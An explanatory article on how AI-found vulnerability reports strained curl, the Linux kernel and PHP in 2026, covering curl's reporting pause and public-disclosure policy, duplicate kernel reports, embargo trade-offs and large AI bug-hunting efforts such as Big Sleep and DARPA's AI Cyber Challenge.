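By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that the team had to handle reports about as fast as they came in, because a growing list of unexamined possible vulnerabilities takes a mental toll. If each report still took as much of the team's time as in 2025, seven a week would take 10 to 84 hours before anyone wrote a patch.

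Stenberg works on curl full time, typically 50 hours a week, and was now spending almost all his days on security reports. His wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about how much he worked. He thought he might soon have to cut his hours, and he was also concerned about his teammates. Halfway through the release cycle, the project already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, more than it had ever announced in one release.

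Other work on curl suffered. In the *Daniel's week* of 5 June, Stenberg (2026) said he had apologised to the mailing list for leaving so many proposed changes unmerged when curl stopped accepting new features for the June release. The release contained fewer new features than the team had wanted.

He asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, which would let the project pay more developers, but he did not expect much to change. In June he thanked two new sponsors, Automattic and CodeRabbit AI, for contributing $1,000 a month, which is far less than a developer's salary.

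People opposed to AI often told him to ignore the reports. He replied in the post *ignore the slop* that most of the reports are accurate, and that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter how somebody found it. Some maintainers also sell support for curl, so they have a contractual duty to provide secure releases. But that duty covers only paying customers, so the team was free to stop listening to everyone else for a while.

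### A month without reports

*curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), published on 15 June, announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. The project closed its HackerOne form and said it would ignore emailed reports. The public trackers for bugs and proposed changes stayed open, and customers with support contracts kept their normal service. The project also moved its next release back two weeks, to 2 September, to give the team time for any backlog.

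A commenter on the Privacy Guides forum, in *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* (2026), called the pause a terrible idea. They argued that by announcing it two weeks early, curl had told attackers when to look for flaws that nobody would fix. curl was also about to release a new version, which might contain new mistakes.

The pause looks less dangerous given how old curl's flaws already are when someone reports them. In early July, Stenberg put their average age at more than eight years and the median at more than six, so another month adds about 1% to the average. But attackers lacked today's AI tools for most of those years, so a flaw may be more likely to be exploited in a month of 2026 than in a typical month of the past. The rules for CVE Numbering Authorities also require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg decided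 that another authority could step in if necessary, and none had to.

On the day the pause ended, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that it was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing features and improving the documentation. One person sent a vulnerability report to his private address, and he ignored it. No company bought a support contract to cover July, so he concluded that commercial users weren't worried. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

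He did worry about a flood of stored-up reports, many of them duplicates. At the rate before the pause, more than 30 could have been waiting. The first arrived half an hour after the form reopened, but only seven came in the first week, and the team confirmed one of them. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* emails for August 2026 describe the report rate as still rather low on 14 August. They also mention one case of old-fashioned slop, from a researcher whose AI had badly misled him.

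The missing reports are hard to explain. Stenberg is on the security teams of a few other projects, which had seen no real slowdown in July, so a general summer lull is unlikely. Some finders may have lost interest once curl stopped answering, or spent the month searching other software. The relief had ended by the *Daniel's week* of 5 September, in which Stenberg (2026) described a long queue of reports, mostly from Aisle. The team had to stop assessing reports for several days to get the September release out properly.

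### Twenty-two vulnerabilities in one release

On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free in curl's code for uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol. Tong found it with OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. In principle, a malicious server could exploit the flaw to run its own code on a machine uploading a file to it.

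This was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The team did not rate it critical because an attack would need many conditions to hold at once, including a particular pattern of memory use that varies between systems. Stenberg expected that most attempts would only crash the program. He recommended the report to his readers and called both it and its reproducer awesome.

The team chose not to rush out an emergency fix, since haste might introduce new mistakes. It cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six and used the time to finish other fixes. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced the release a week ahead without giving details of the serious flaw. curl 8.23.0 came out on 14 October with fixes for that flaw and 21 less serious ones.

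Aisle has found more of curl's vulnerabilities than anyone else. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg credits it with 35 published CVE records over about a year and has only praise for working with it. Skilled people at Aisle check what its tools find, and its employees have contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. Aisle may therefore cause less work per vulnerability than a stranger who sends one long report and offers no help with the fix.

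Stenberg repeatedly underestimated the year's total. In April he expected close to 50 CVE records for 2026, and in June about 60. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities, nearly as many as the 87 that the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Only 14 of the 81 came from mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented. A tool that detects memory errors would be little help in confirming most of the others.

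The supply of undiscovered bugs may eventually run down. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic between servers, commented under Stenberg's April post that the project was clearing a long backlog, including bugs more than ten years old. He expected fewer reports and maintenance releases once the backlog was gone. Curl's flaws also tend to be old, which is consistent with his view. Stenberg was less sure, because the tools keep improving and developers add new flaws when they fix bugs or write features.

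### Minor flaws in public

On 26 October, twelve days after the October release, curl stopped handling most vulnerabilities in private. It now asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues and keeps HackerOne for high and critical ones. The Linux kernel has adopted a similar policy. People unsure of a curl flaw's severity can still use HackerOne, where the team will assess it and, if the flaw is minor, ask for a new report on GitHub. Over the last few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity.

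A maintainer marks each new report for assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then rates it low, medium or not a vulnerability, and will reconsider if someone objects convincingly. The team merges a fix as soon as one works and drafts the advisory in public. The CVE database entry appears only with the next release, perhaps several weeks later.

Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* presents the change as a matter of survival. He concedes that each report takes as much work as before, but hopes that more people will share it. Outsiders can help judge a report, find the version where the flaw began and check the fix. Many researchers were already checking fixes, but only after curl announced the vulnerabilities, when they would give the patches to their AI tools and look for similar mistakes nearby. If they do that before the release, curl can fix what they find in the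 same version. A public list also lets a finder check for duplicates before sending a report.

Attackers can read the reports too. Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw, which is why the policy covers only flaws below high severity. The increase is limited because curl already merged fixes for lesser flaws into its public code as soon as they were ready, often weeks before the release, and an attacker who watched the code could have spotted some of them. The new policy saves attackers that work and also gives them the time between the report and the fix.

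Someone might also post a serious flaw in public because they thought it was minor. Stenberg considers this unlikely, since it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. The tendency to exaggerate takes up so much of the team's time, but it makes this mistake rarer. A harder case would be two minor flaws that an attacker could combine into a serious one, because the team rates flaws one at a time and both would be public before anyone noticed the connection.

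The team also considered dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it because a rejected reporter can appeal within the CVE programme, and if the flaw is real, another organisation may issue the record instead.

### Forty-five findings in one email

In late October the maintainer Max Dymond enrolled curl in OSS Scanner. Anthropic runs the scans on its own machines and sends the results to the project, much as Google does with OSS-Fuzz. Early on 5 November, soon after the new policy began, curl received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. The delivery also included 23 findings labelled as ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed when Stenberg wrote about it.

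Each of the 45 had its own report and reproducer, and many came with a suggested patch. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he posted them as separate public issues over several days to avoid overwhelming the other maintainers. Their initial verdicts were as follows.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 | 11% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
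| The matter backwards | 1 | 2% |

The finding in the last row described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

The batch therefore has two quite different success rates:

$$\frac{5}{45} \approx 11\% \qquad\qquad \frac{5+36}{45} \approx 91\%$$

Only 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities, as the email had called them, but 91% were real problems of some kind.

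The 11% matters because security teams around the world respond to each CVE record by checking their systems and installing updates, and Stenberg estimates that curl's library runs in about thirty billion installations. If curl had accepted every "vulnerability" label, it would have published 45 advisories instead of five, and the work prompted by the other 40 would have protected nobody.

The 91% figure matters when a project decides whether to read such a batch. A maintainer who knew only the lower figure might delete the email and miss five vulnerabilities and 36 other bugs. But 91% is not high enough to justify applying the suggested patches without reading them, as the backwards finding shows.

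About 43% of ordinary reports to curl in 2026 described a bug that wasn't a vulnerability. If the share confirmed as vulnerabilities stayed near April's 15 to 16%, a little under 60% of the reports described a real problem, and roughly a quarter of those problems were vulnerabilities. A much larger share of OSS Scanner's reports described real problems, but only five of those 41 problems, or 12%, were vulnerabilities.

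Factors other than the scanner probably explain part of the difference. The team had recently raised its threshold for calling a flaw a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Other people and tools had also been searching curl for months and had already reported many of the vulnerabilities. Stenberg described the reports as high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

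He also complained that the reports were excessively long, even for simple problems, and thought human reporters still did far better on this point. Some of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. When he published his account, eleven of the bugs still had no fix.

Most of the findings also described problems that no user had ever run into. Such flaws can still be harmful, because attackers deliberately do things that ordinary users never do, but the team had found no realistic attack for 36 of these findings. A bug that ordinary users don't encounter and attackers can't exploit is less urgent to fix than most of a maintainer's other work.

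Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Leaving might not save much work, since he also expected that other people would have reported the same problems independently. It could also mean missing serious flaws, because the same service had found the year's most serious one seven weeks earlier.

### Why the tools overrate security consequences

Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends partly on facts outside the source code. These include the project's threat model (its view of who might attack the software and what they can already do), the limits it has documented, and who controls the input that triggers the bug.

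Three of the five claims in the Mythos report correctly describe shortcomings in curl's code, but curl's documentation tells application developers about them, so the developers are responsible for dealing with them. Stenberg's guide for reporters says that a documented problem "likely isn't a vulnerability".

Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability can depend on who controls the input. When curl checked a website's certificate, it could wrongly accept a server name that began with a dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so in practice an attacker would need access to the victim's own machine or network. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but declined to issue a CVE record. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026, then agreed with the decision.

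The other bug let a server use a name ending in a dot to set a cookie for unrelated sites, such as every site under co.uk, which curl normally forbids. Names ending in a dot do work on the ordinary internet, and the server chooses which cookies to send. curl accepted this one as a vulnerability. In both cases an extra dot defeated a comparison of names, so a tool that looked only at the comparison would probably rate the two bugs the same.

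A reproducer doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows only that a sequence is possible. Stenberg describes two kinds of AI-made reports with working reproducers. Some combine curl's options in sequences no real application is likely to use. In others, the fault would occur every time, so a developer would notice it long before releasing the application.

The way people run these searches probably adds to the problem. They ask the tool for vulnerabilities, and missing one looks worse for them than rating a bug too high, which does them no harm. Past advisories may also mislead a tool. The Mythos scan used curl's list of earlier vulnerabilities to look for variants, but curl compiled that list under a lower threshold than it uses now.

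A tool could find some of the missing information in curl's documentation and severity guidelines. Finding out how people use curl is harder. Stenberg admits that the maintainers don't know either, so they rate each flaw only from curl's point of view, and affected users may reasonably rate it differently.

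## The Linux kernel: the same flaw reported by several people

curl's security team sees every report the project receives, so it can usually tell when a finding arrives twice. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is far too big for one team to know all of it. Its code falls into subsystems such as networking, file systems and device drivers, each with its own maintainers. By the spring of 2026, those maintainers and the kernel's security officers were spending much of their time on flaws that somebody else had already reported.

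### A private list and a short embargo

The security officers share a private mailing list. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, they help verify reports, find the right developers and fix the flaws. They can't sign non-disclosure agreements, and a separate team assigns CVE numbers. Someone who finds a flaw should write to the maintainers of the affected code. A script in the kernel source looks up the maintainers by file name.

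Kernel embargoes are much shorter than the 90 days Google allows. An embargo starts only when the developers have a robust fix. The reporter or an affected company can then ask them to delay its release for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that companies can test it and prepare a large rollout. If a bug is already public, the developers release the fix immediately.

The officers keep reports to the list, and the discussions about them, confidential forever, even after the fix is out. A finder therefore can't check whether someone else has already reported the same flaw. If five people find it, each writes a report in good faith, and someone has to answer all five.

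### From three reports a week to ten a day

In a March 2026 comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who created HAProxy and has long helped maintain the kernel's stable releases, described how the list had changed. About two years earlier, it had received two or three reports a week. Over the following year this rose to about ten a week, an increase Tarreau attributed to AI slop. Since the start of 2026, five to ten reports had arrived every day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

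Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week, 12 to 35 times the rate two years earlier. As at curl, the accurate reports came after the slop.

Tarreau also said that every day the list received reports of the same bug from two different people, which had never happened before. The two people had sometimes used slightly different tools. Even one duplicate a day would make up 10 to 20% of the reports.

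Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases and belongs to the security team, wrote on a public mailing list that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Clemens Lang had just told the same list about duplicate reports from independent groups during an embargo.

Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote in the abstract for a July keynote, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, that the networking subsystem was "taking the brunt" of the reports. Networking code handles data from strangers, so a serious flaw there can be especially dangerous, and many people who use AI tools to look for kernel flaws probably start there.

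Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained about the duplicates in May, when he announced a test version of Linux 7.1. He called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). He said different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, and maintainers were spending all their time forwarding reports to the right people or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

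Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* puts part of the blame on the private list, where reporters can't see what others have sent. This secrecy can explain only the duplicates that arrive while a flaw is still unfixed. It can't explain the reports of bugs fixed a month earlier, because the fixed code was public and maintainers could point to a public discussion of it. The finder only had to check a recent version of the kernel. In an older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, from before the rules on AI, the developers already complained that a significant part of reports concerned bugs they had fixed.

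### The rules for AI-found bugs

The kernel developers changed their documentation twice. The first change, for Linux 7.0, clarified what a security report must contain. According to daily.dev's *Linux 7.0-rc7 adding more documentation for AI tools*, AI-generated reports often lacked usable detail, and maintainers had to follow up with the reporters several times.

Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that Tarreau wrote the second round, for Linux 7.1. The main rule in that round is that people who use AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public" because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

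Reporters are still told "do not publicly share a reproducer", because attackers could use it. They should only mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. They must also test the reproducer thoroughly. If the tool can't produce one that works, "the validity of the report should be seriously questioned".

Reports go "directly to the affected subsystem's maintainers". Reporters used to copy in the security officers every time. Under a change that Tarreau proposed on 3 May, they must do so only if the message has two or fewer recipients. Newcomers should also do it for their first few reports, and other reporters can do it if they need help, for instance because nobody has replied within a week.

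The instructions are not entirely consistent. One passage assumes that AI-found reports will go to a public list. Under the checklist for AI assistants, however, the report and reproducer go only to the maintainers, while the patch also goes to the list. Reporters who are unsure whether an issue is a security bug are told to report it privately. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* interprets the rules as reserving the private list for serious, actively exploitable vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw with AI could therefore find support in the documentation for reporting it either publicly or privately.

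The reasoning behind the main rule is older than AI bug-finding. Finders could already report a flaw publicly if anyone could find it again with a widely available scanner, and the developers have now extended that exception to AI-based tools. In effect, they treat a language model as another scanner, which is fair if most people who run one get much the same results.

The rule covers AI-discovered bugs, so someone who only asked a chatbot to describe a crash can still report it privately. Maintainers often can't tell whether AI found a bug or only helped describe it, and curl's experience with its submission form suggests that some reporters will hide their use of AI if admitting it puts them at a disadvantage.

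Most of the other requirements are meant to save maintainers time. Reports should be short, in plain text, and limited to consequences the reporter can verify. "Latest mainline" is not an acceptable version number, since it refers to different code every few days. Reporters should also use common sense about old code. If nobody has touched a file for more than a year and only one person maintains it, it probably has almost no users, and a flaw in it may not be worth that person's time.

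Reporters should also propose and test a fix, which helps avoid duplicates. A reporter who writes a patch against the current code will usually notice if someone has already changed the faulty lines. In May, Torvalds told people to create a patch and add "real value" to what the AI had done. According to Tom's Hardware, Kroah-Hartman runs a bug-finding system called Clanker T1000 on a desktop computer, writes fixes for what it finds and submits them publicly under his own name. The next person to find the same bug can look up his patch, whereas they couldn't see a private report.

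### Why different people find the same flaw

Everyone who searches the kernel has the same source code, and many of them use the same few models with similar instructions. Two teams that each had a model rank the files before searching, as Anthropic does, would probably start with many of the same ones. The kernel's past fixes are also public, so everyone who looks for similar mistakes elsewhere gets the same hints. When a company releases a better model, many people can begin searching with it on the same day, which may be one reason reports of a flaw arrive together. In the mailing-list thread, Jacob Bachmeyer advised assuming that any language model will give a similar result to another person who asks a similar question.

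A model's output varies from run to run, so two people won't get identical lists of flaws. But if a flaw turns up in a third of all runs, someone who runs the search ten times has a 98% chance of finding it. For a flaw that turns up in one run in a thousand, the chance is only 1%. Repeating the search therefore leads nearly everybody to the same moderately easy flaws, while few people find the rarest ones.

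A 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws a year, a figure cited by Lbath and colleagues. If that rate is constant, the chance of rediscovery within any five days is about 0.08%, or one flaw in 1,250. At five to ten reports a day, the kernel list would then receive a duplicate of an unfixed flaw once every four to eight months, but Tarreau was seeing duplicates every day.

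The comparison isn't exact. People who keep a flaw secret have usually chosen one that is valuable and hard to find, while the kernel list receives many minor bugs. Some of Tarreau's duplicates may also have concerned flaws that already had a fix. Still, one rate is more than a hundred times the other, and these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

An invented example shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of people searching. Suppose that 20 groups each have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw during its embargo. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

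$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The groups' chances of finding a given flaw are probably not independent, because groups using the same model tend to find and miss the same flaws. To see the effect, suppose that one flaw in ten is easy to find and the rest are hard, with the chances below. Each group's average chance of finding a flaw is still 5%.

| Flaw | Share of all flaws | Chance for each group | Chance that at least one of 20 groups finds it |
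|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| Hard | 90% | 1% | 18% |
| Average | | 5% | 26% |

For a flaw picked at random, the risk is now 26% instead of 64%. But an embargo begins because somebody has found the flaw, and people find easy flaws much more often than hard ones. If another group with the same chances as the 20 has just reported a flaw, there is an 82% chance that it is an easy one and about an 85% chance that at least one of the 20 will find it too.

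So the simple calculation probably understates the risk for a typical reported flaw and greatly overstates it for one that is hard to find. Maintainers can't tell from a single report which kind they have. A second report of the same flaw within days is a strong sign that it is easy to find, so it is a reason to hurry. But maintainers first have to recognise that two differently worded reports describe the same flaw, a job people now try to give to AI.

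### Is an AI-found flaw already public?

Torvalds wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". Bachmeyer had drawn the same conclusion in April, and Kroah-Hartman's and Lang's duplicates were evidence for it. Another participant in that thread was tempted to stop working under embargo on flaws found with language models, because there were so many reports and the details might come out early anyway.

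Valsorda goes further and no longer thinks that maintainers owe vulnerability reports special treatment, since anyone can now get the same findings from a model. Attackers probably have as much trouble as defenders in working out which findings are real, so he doesn't claim that access to these findings makes attacks easy.

He was uncomfortable with his conclusion. A few days before publishing it, he had argued that curl went too far by not taking reports for a month, because ignoring a security report felt wrong to him. By the time he wrote the essay, he could no longer argue that handling such reports was the best way to protect users.

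However, a duplicate report shows only that a second honest person has found the flaw, not that an attacker has. An attacker would have to search the same code, pick out the real flaw and build a working attack, and many attackers never search for new flaws. Publication reveals the flaw to all of them. Lbath and colleagues note that no source yet attributes a measurable share of intrusions to agents based on language models. Still, a single capable attacker can do a lot of damage with a flaw that the maintainers wrongly believe to be secret.

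The argument also depends on who has access to good models. Most attackers could not run Claude Mythos Preview when it came out in April 2026, because access was restricted. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months later. In Anthropic's comparison on flaws in browser engines, GLM 5.3 built a complete working attack in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. By this measure, open models caught up as quickly as Valsorda had predicted in June. Across twelve security benchmarks, though, open models trail closed ones by about eight months.

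A flaw that only the best restricted model can find, or that took an expert weeks of work with an AI tool, might therefore stay hidden for a full 90-day embargo, and quite possibly for the kernel's much shorter one. The kernel's rule treats both kinds of flaw as public, just like a bug that anyone could find in an afternoon.

Publishing a report before a fix exists also leaves users with no patch to install. The kernel developers try to limit the danger by keeping reproducers private, but this may not help much for long. They say AI tools can often write reproducers, so an attacker who reads a public report could try to generate one.

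Handling security flaws in public is less risky for the kernel than for many projects. Its developers often merge a fix within days, and they never allowed long embargoes. They also believe that a small closed group tends to produce worse fixes, because it can miss legitimate uses of the code and can't test as widely. If a project that needs months to agree on a fix handled flaws in public, its users would be exposed for all that time.

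curl's October policy goes by severity instead and keeps only serious flaws private. Severity is a guide to how much harm attackers could do with a public report, while the use of AI is a guide to how likely they are to know already. The two policies disagree most about a severe flaw that AI tools can find, and PHP had one of those that same month.

### The PHP collision

The programming language PHP runs on the servers of about 70% of websites, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). The two flaws known as PHP2Shell were in PHP itself, so a website could be exposed even if its own code was secure. Both received a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif found the flaws.

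Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues. By the RAND estimate, the chance of even one rediscovery in that time would be about 0.7%. One case can't establish a new rate, especially one that people noticed because it was so dramatic. But it shows that several parties can find the same critical flaw in heavily used software at about the same time, and that duplicate reports aren't limited to the minor bugs that fill the kernel's list.

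The finders and PHP's developers planned to publish on 22 October. Details leaked on 20 October, and PHP released its patches the next day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. How strongly this supports Torvalds's view depends on whether the attempts came before or after the leak. Attempts before the leak would suggest that attackers had found the flaws themselves or learned of them early, but attempts in the day after it could have come from people who had read the leaked details. In that case, secrecy had protected users until the leak. According to Constantin, OpenAI maintains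 that AI found the flaws before attackers did.

The history of one of the flaws makes the case for secrecy look weaker. According to the PHP Foundation, which Greig quotes, the flaw dates back to a security audit in 2024. The developers knew of no way to use it to run code on a server, and each possible fix might break existing programs, give attackers a new way to crash servers or require changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decides by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so work on the fix stalled and restarted for months. The flaws drew serious attention only in August 2026, after an outside review by AI companies.

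A public discussion might have ended that deadlock sooner, since the developers of the affected extensions could have taken part. But attackers would also have learned about an unfixed flaw in software that most websites use. The single day after the leak gave an idea of how bad that could be. If PHP's developers had treated the flaws as public in August, users would have been exposed until the team agreed on a solution, and it had failed to agree on one for one of the flaws since 2024.

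PHP would probably have done better with an embargo of two or three weeks and a firm deadline. The developers would still have had some protection while they chose a fix, and there would have been less time for others to find the flaw or for the details to leak. Both become more likely as more people learn of a flaw.

### Will the duplicates stop?

Kernel maintainers met in Prague on 8 October for their annual invitation-only meeting, which the *Call for topics for the 2026 Maintainers Summit* describes as a place to discuss how kernel development works. Lbath and colleagues cite a report on the meeting as one source for the view that the surge of findings will end once people have searched the existing code.

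If this happens, embargoes may become useful again. Once the tools have found most of the easy flaws, a newly reported flaw is more likely to be hard to find, so fewer people will find it independently. With the invented numbers in the table, the chance that at least one of the 20 groups also finds the flaw would drop from about 85% to 18%.

Duplicate reports don't necessarily mean that few flaws remain. Suppose two groups each find 40 flaws, and 20 of these are the same. If their searches were independent, the total would be about 80, because each group found half of what the other found and so probably about half of all the flaws. But if both groups use the same model, their findings will overlap heavily even when thousands of flaws remain that the model can't find. Lbath and colleagues found no sign so far that old flaws are running out in the code whose age they could determine. A better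 model could also make many of the hard flaws easy to find for many people at once.

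## Large searches that found real flaws: Big Sleep, the AI Cyber Challenge and Claude Mythos Preview

The curl team and the kernel's security officers see only the reports that reach them. They can't tell how much code a finder searched, or how many candidate findings the finder discarded before reporting. Google, the American defence research agency DARPA and Anthropic have each organised a large search and published figures about it. With those figures, we can ask what share of the findings held up and who judged them.

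### Big Sleep

Big Sleep, which Google DeepMind helped to build, is the successor to Naptime, Project Zero's early agent. In November 2024, Google announced Big Sleep's first real-world find, a memory error in SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside most phones and browsers. The researchers had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for similar mistakes that nobody had fixed, which is easier than searching from nothing. The agent wrote a test case, ran it and got a crash. SQLite's developers fixed the error the same day, before it had reached an official release. The researchers then failed to find it again in 150 processor-hours of fuzzing.

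Before Google reports a finding, its Big Sleep agent must make the program fail, and a human expert then reviews the result. In August 2025, Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws in FFmpeg, ImageMagick and other open-source software. It said the agent had found and reproduced each one without human help.

Big Sleep's output is small. Lbath and colleagues counted 87 reports on its public tracker at the end of October 2026, and maintainers had fixed 82 of the flaws. Curl alone would have received 87 reports in about ten weeks at its April rate. A fix doesn't strictly confirm a flaw, but maintainers seldom fix flaws that don't exist, so probably at least 94% of the reports described something real. However, the count excludes whatever human reviewers had already rejected.

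### FFmpeg's complaint

FFmpeg is a set of tools and libraries for encoding and decoding video, and volunteers do much of the work on it. In late 2025 its developers publicly objected to a Big Sleep report about their decoder for LucasArts Smush, a video format from 1990s computer games. They said the decoder was there to play the first 10 to 20 frames of the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. They fixed the flaw but called such reports "CVE slop".

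The word is misleading here, because nobody disputed that the bug existed. The developers objected that a very rich company was paying to find flaws in code that people had written as a hobby, and leaving the same people to write the fixes under a 90-day deadline. They wanted Google to send patches with its reports or give the project money.

Google also publishes a notice about a week after it reports a flaw, which added to the pressure. The notice names the project and the date of the report but gives no technical details. Project Zero introduced this practice in July 2025, with Big Sleep taking part in the trial. Project Zero said that companies that build on open-source code often learn of fixes late and that an early notice would help them prepare.

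Google's strongest argument is that the format's age doesn't protect anyone. FFmpeg can choose a decoder by looking at the file, so an attacker could send a Smush video to somebody who has never heard of the game. If the program that opens the video includes that decoder, the attacker can reach the flaw. This is like the photo-sharing site in the PicRead example, rather than the folder of icons.

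That answers whether to report the flaw, but not who should fix it. Google was in a better position to help with fixes than most finders. According to Lbath and colleagues, its patch-writing agent CodeMender had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. A maintainer still has to review a patch from outside, so one from Google would have reduced the volunteers' work without removing it. It seems fair to ask a finder with Google's resources for a patch, but less fair to ask a student who stumbles on a crash.

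### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran for two years and ended in August 2025. Seven teams reached the final, each with a system that had to find and patch flaws without human help during the contest. The organisers took real open-source projects written in C and Java, planted flaws in them, and gave the systems the source code and fuzz harnesses. Systems scored points for inputs that triggered a flaw and for patches that stopped the failure without breaking the program.

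Most of the systems combined a fuzzer with one or more language models, because the two make up for each other's weaknesses. A fuzzer can try thousands of inputs a second, but it changes them without regard to their meaning. If PicRead rejects every file whose header lacks a correct checksum, random changes will almost never produce a file that passes. A language model is far slower, but it can read the code that checks the header and write a small program that produces valid files. The fuzzer then varies the rest of the file.

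After a crash, the models also read the crash report and the surrounding code, worked out a likely cause and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program, reran the crashing input and ran the project's tests. If something failed, the system sent the error message back to the model for another attempt. Team Atlanta, which won, ran several bug-finding engines side by side so that if one failed, the others would keep running.

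DARPA reported that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Each task, an assignment to search a piece of code, cost about $152 on average. Some searches found no flaws, so the cost per flaw must have been higher.

Prices have fallen since. Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 post titled *Reproducing top results from the AIxCC with general access AI models and $600*.

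### Why planted flaws are weaker evidence

Lbath and colleagues count results on planted flaws only as benchmark evidence and base their conclusions on real software, for good reasons. Whoever plants a flaw must know that it can be triggered, and in this contest it also had to be reachable from a harness that the organisers supplied. The systems therefore did not have to determine whether any real application uses the code as the harness does, or whether the maintainers would consider the result a vulnerability. Those two questions cause the most trouble at curl. Planted flaws may also look like textbook mistakes, while the flaws left in old code are the ones that earlier reviewers and tools missed.

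The test for the patches was also easier. A patch can stop one crashing input and pass every existing test without fixing the underlying mistake. Lbath and colleagues consider both checks necessary but not sufficient, and want a maintainer or an independent reviewer to confirm the fix.

Planted flaws do have one advantage, which is that somebody knows how many there are. Two different measures are relevant here:

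$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct findings}}{\text{all findings delivered}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{flaws found}}{\text{all flaws present}}$$

Maintainers need precision because they have to read the reports, while recall matters to anyone who wants to know whether the code is now safe. Nobody can calculate recall on real software without knowing how many flaws remain, but contest organisers can calculate it, at least for the flaws they planted.

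The 18 unplanted flaws are better evidence of practical value, though they were few. The systems' later results are better evidence still. FuzzingBrain, one finalist team's system, had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects by February 2026, according to a post that Lbath and colleagues cite.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began its search with Claude Opus 4.6, a model older than Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (February 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. The team had given it debuggers and fuzzers but no special instructions.

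Claude Mythos Preview followed in April, together with Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations used the restricted model on their own software. One of the launch examples was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing* reports that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. A fuzzer can miss a flaw that appears only for a value it is very unlikely to generate, while someone reading the code may spot it.

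Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first public totals in May. The partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'. The partners produced these counts themselves, and most of the software is their own.

For open-source software, Anthropic ran the search itself on more than 1,000 projects. There the path from a raw finding to a report has several steps:

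1. The model produces a candidate, which is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, and gives it a severity rating.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, decides whether it is real and rates its severity again. Anthropic sends the firms the candidates with high and critical ratings first.
3. If the flaw is real, somebody checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers.
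4. The maintainers assess the report, and fix the flaw if they agree.

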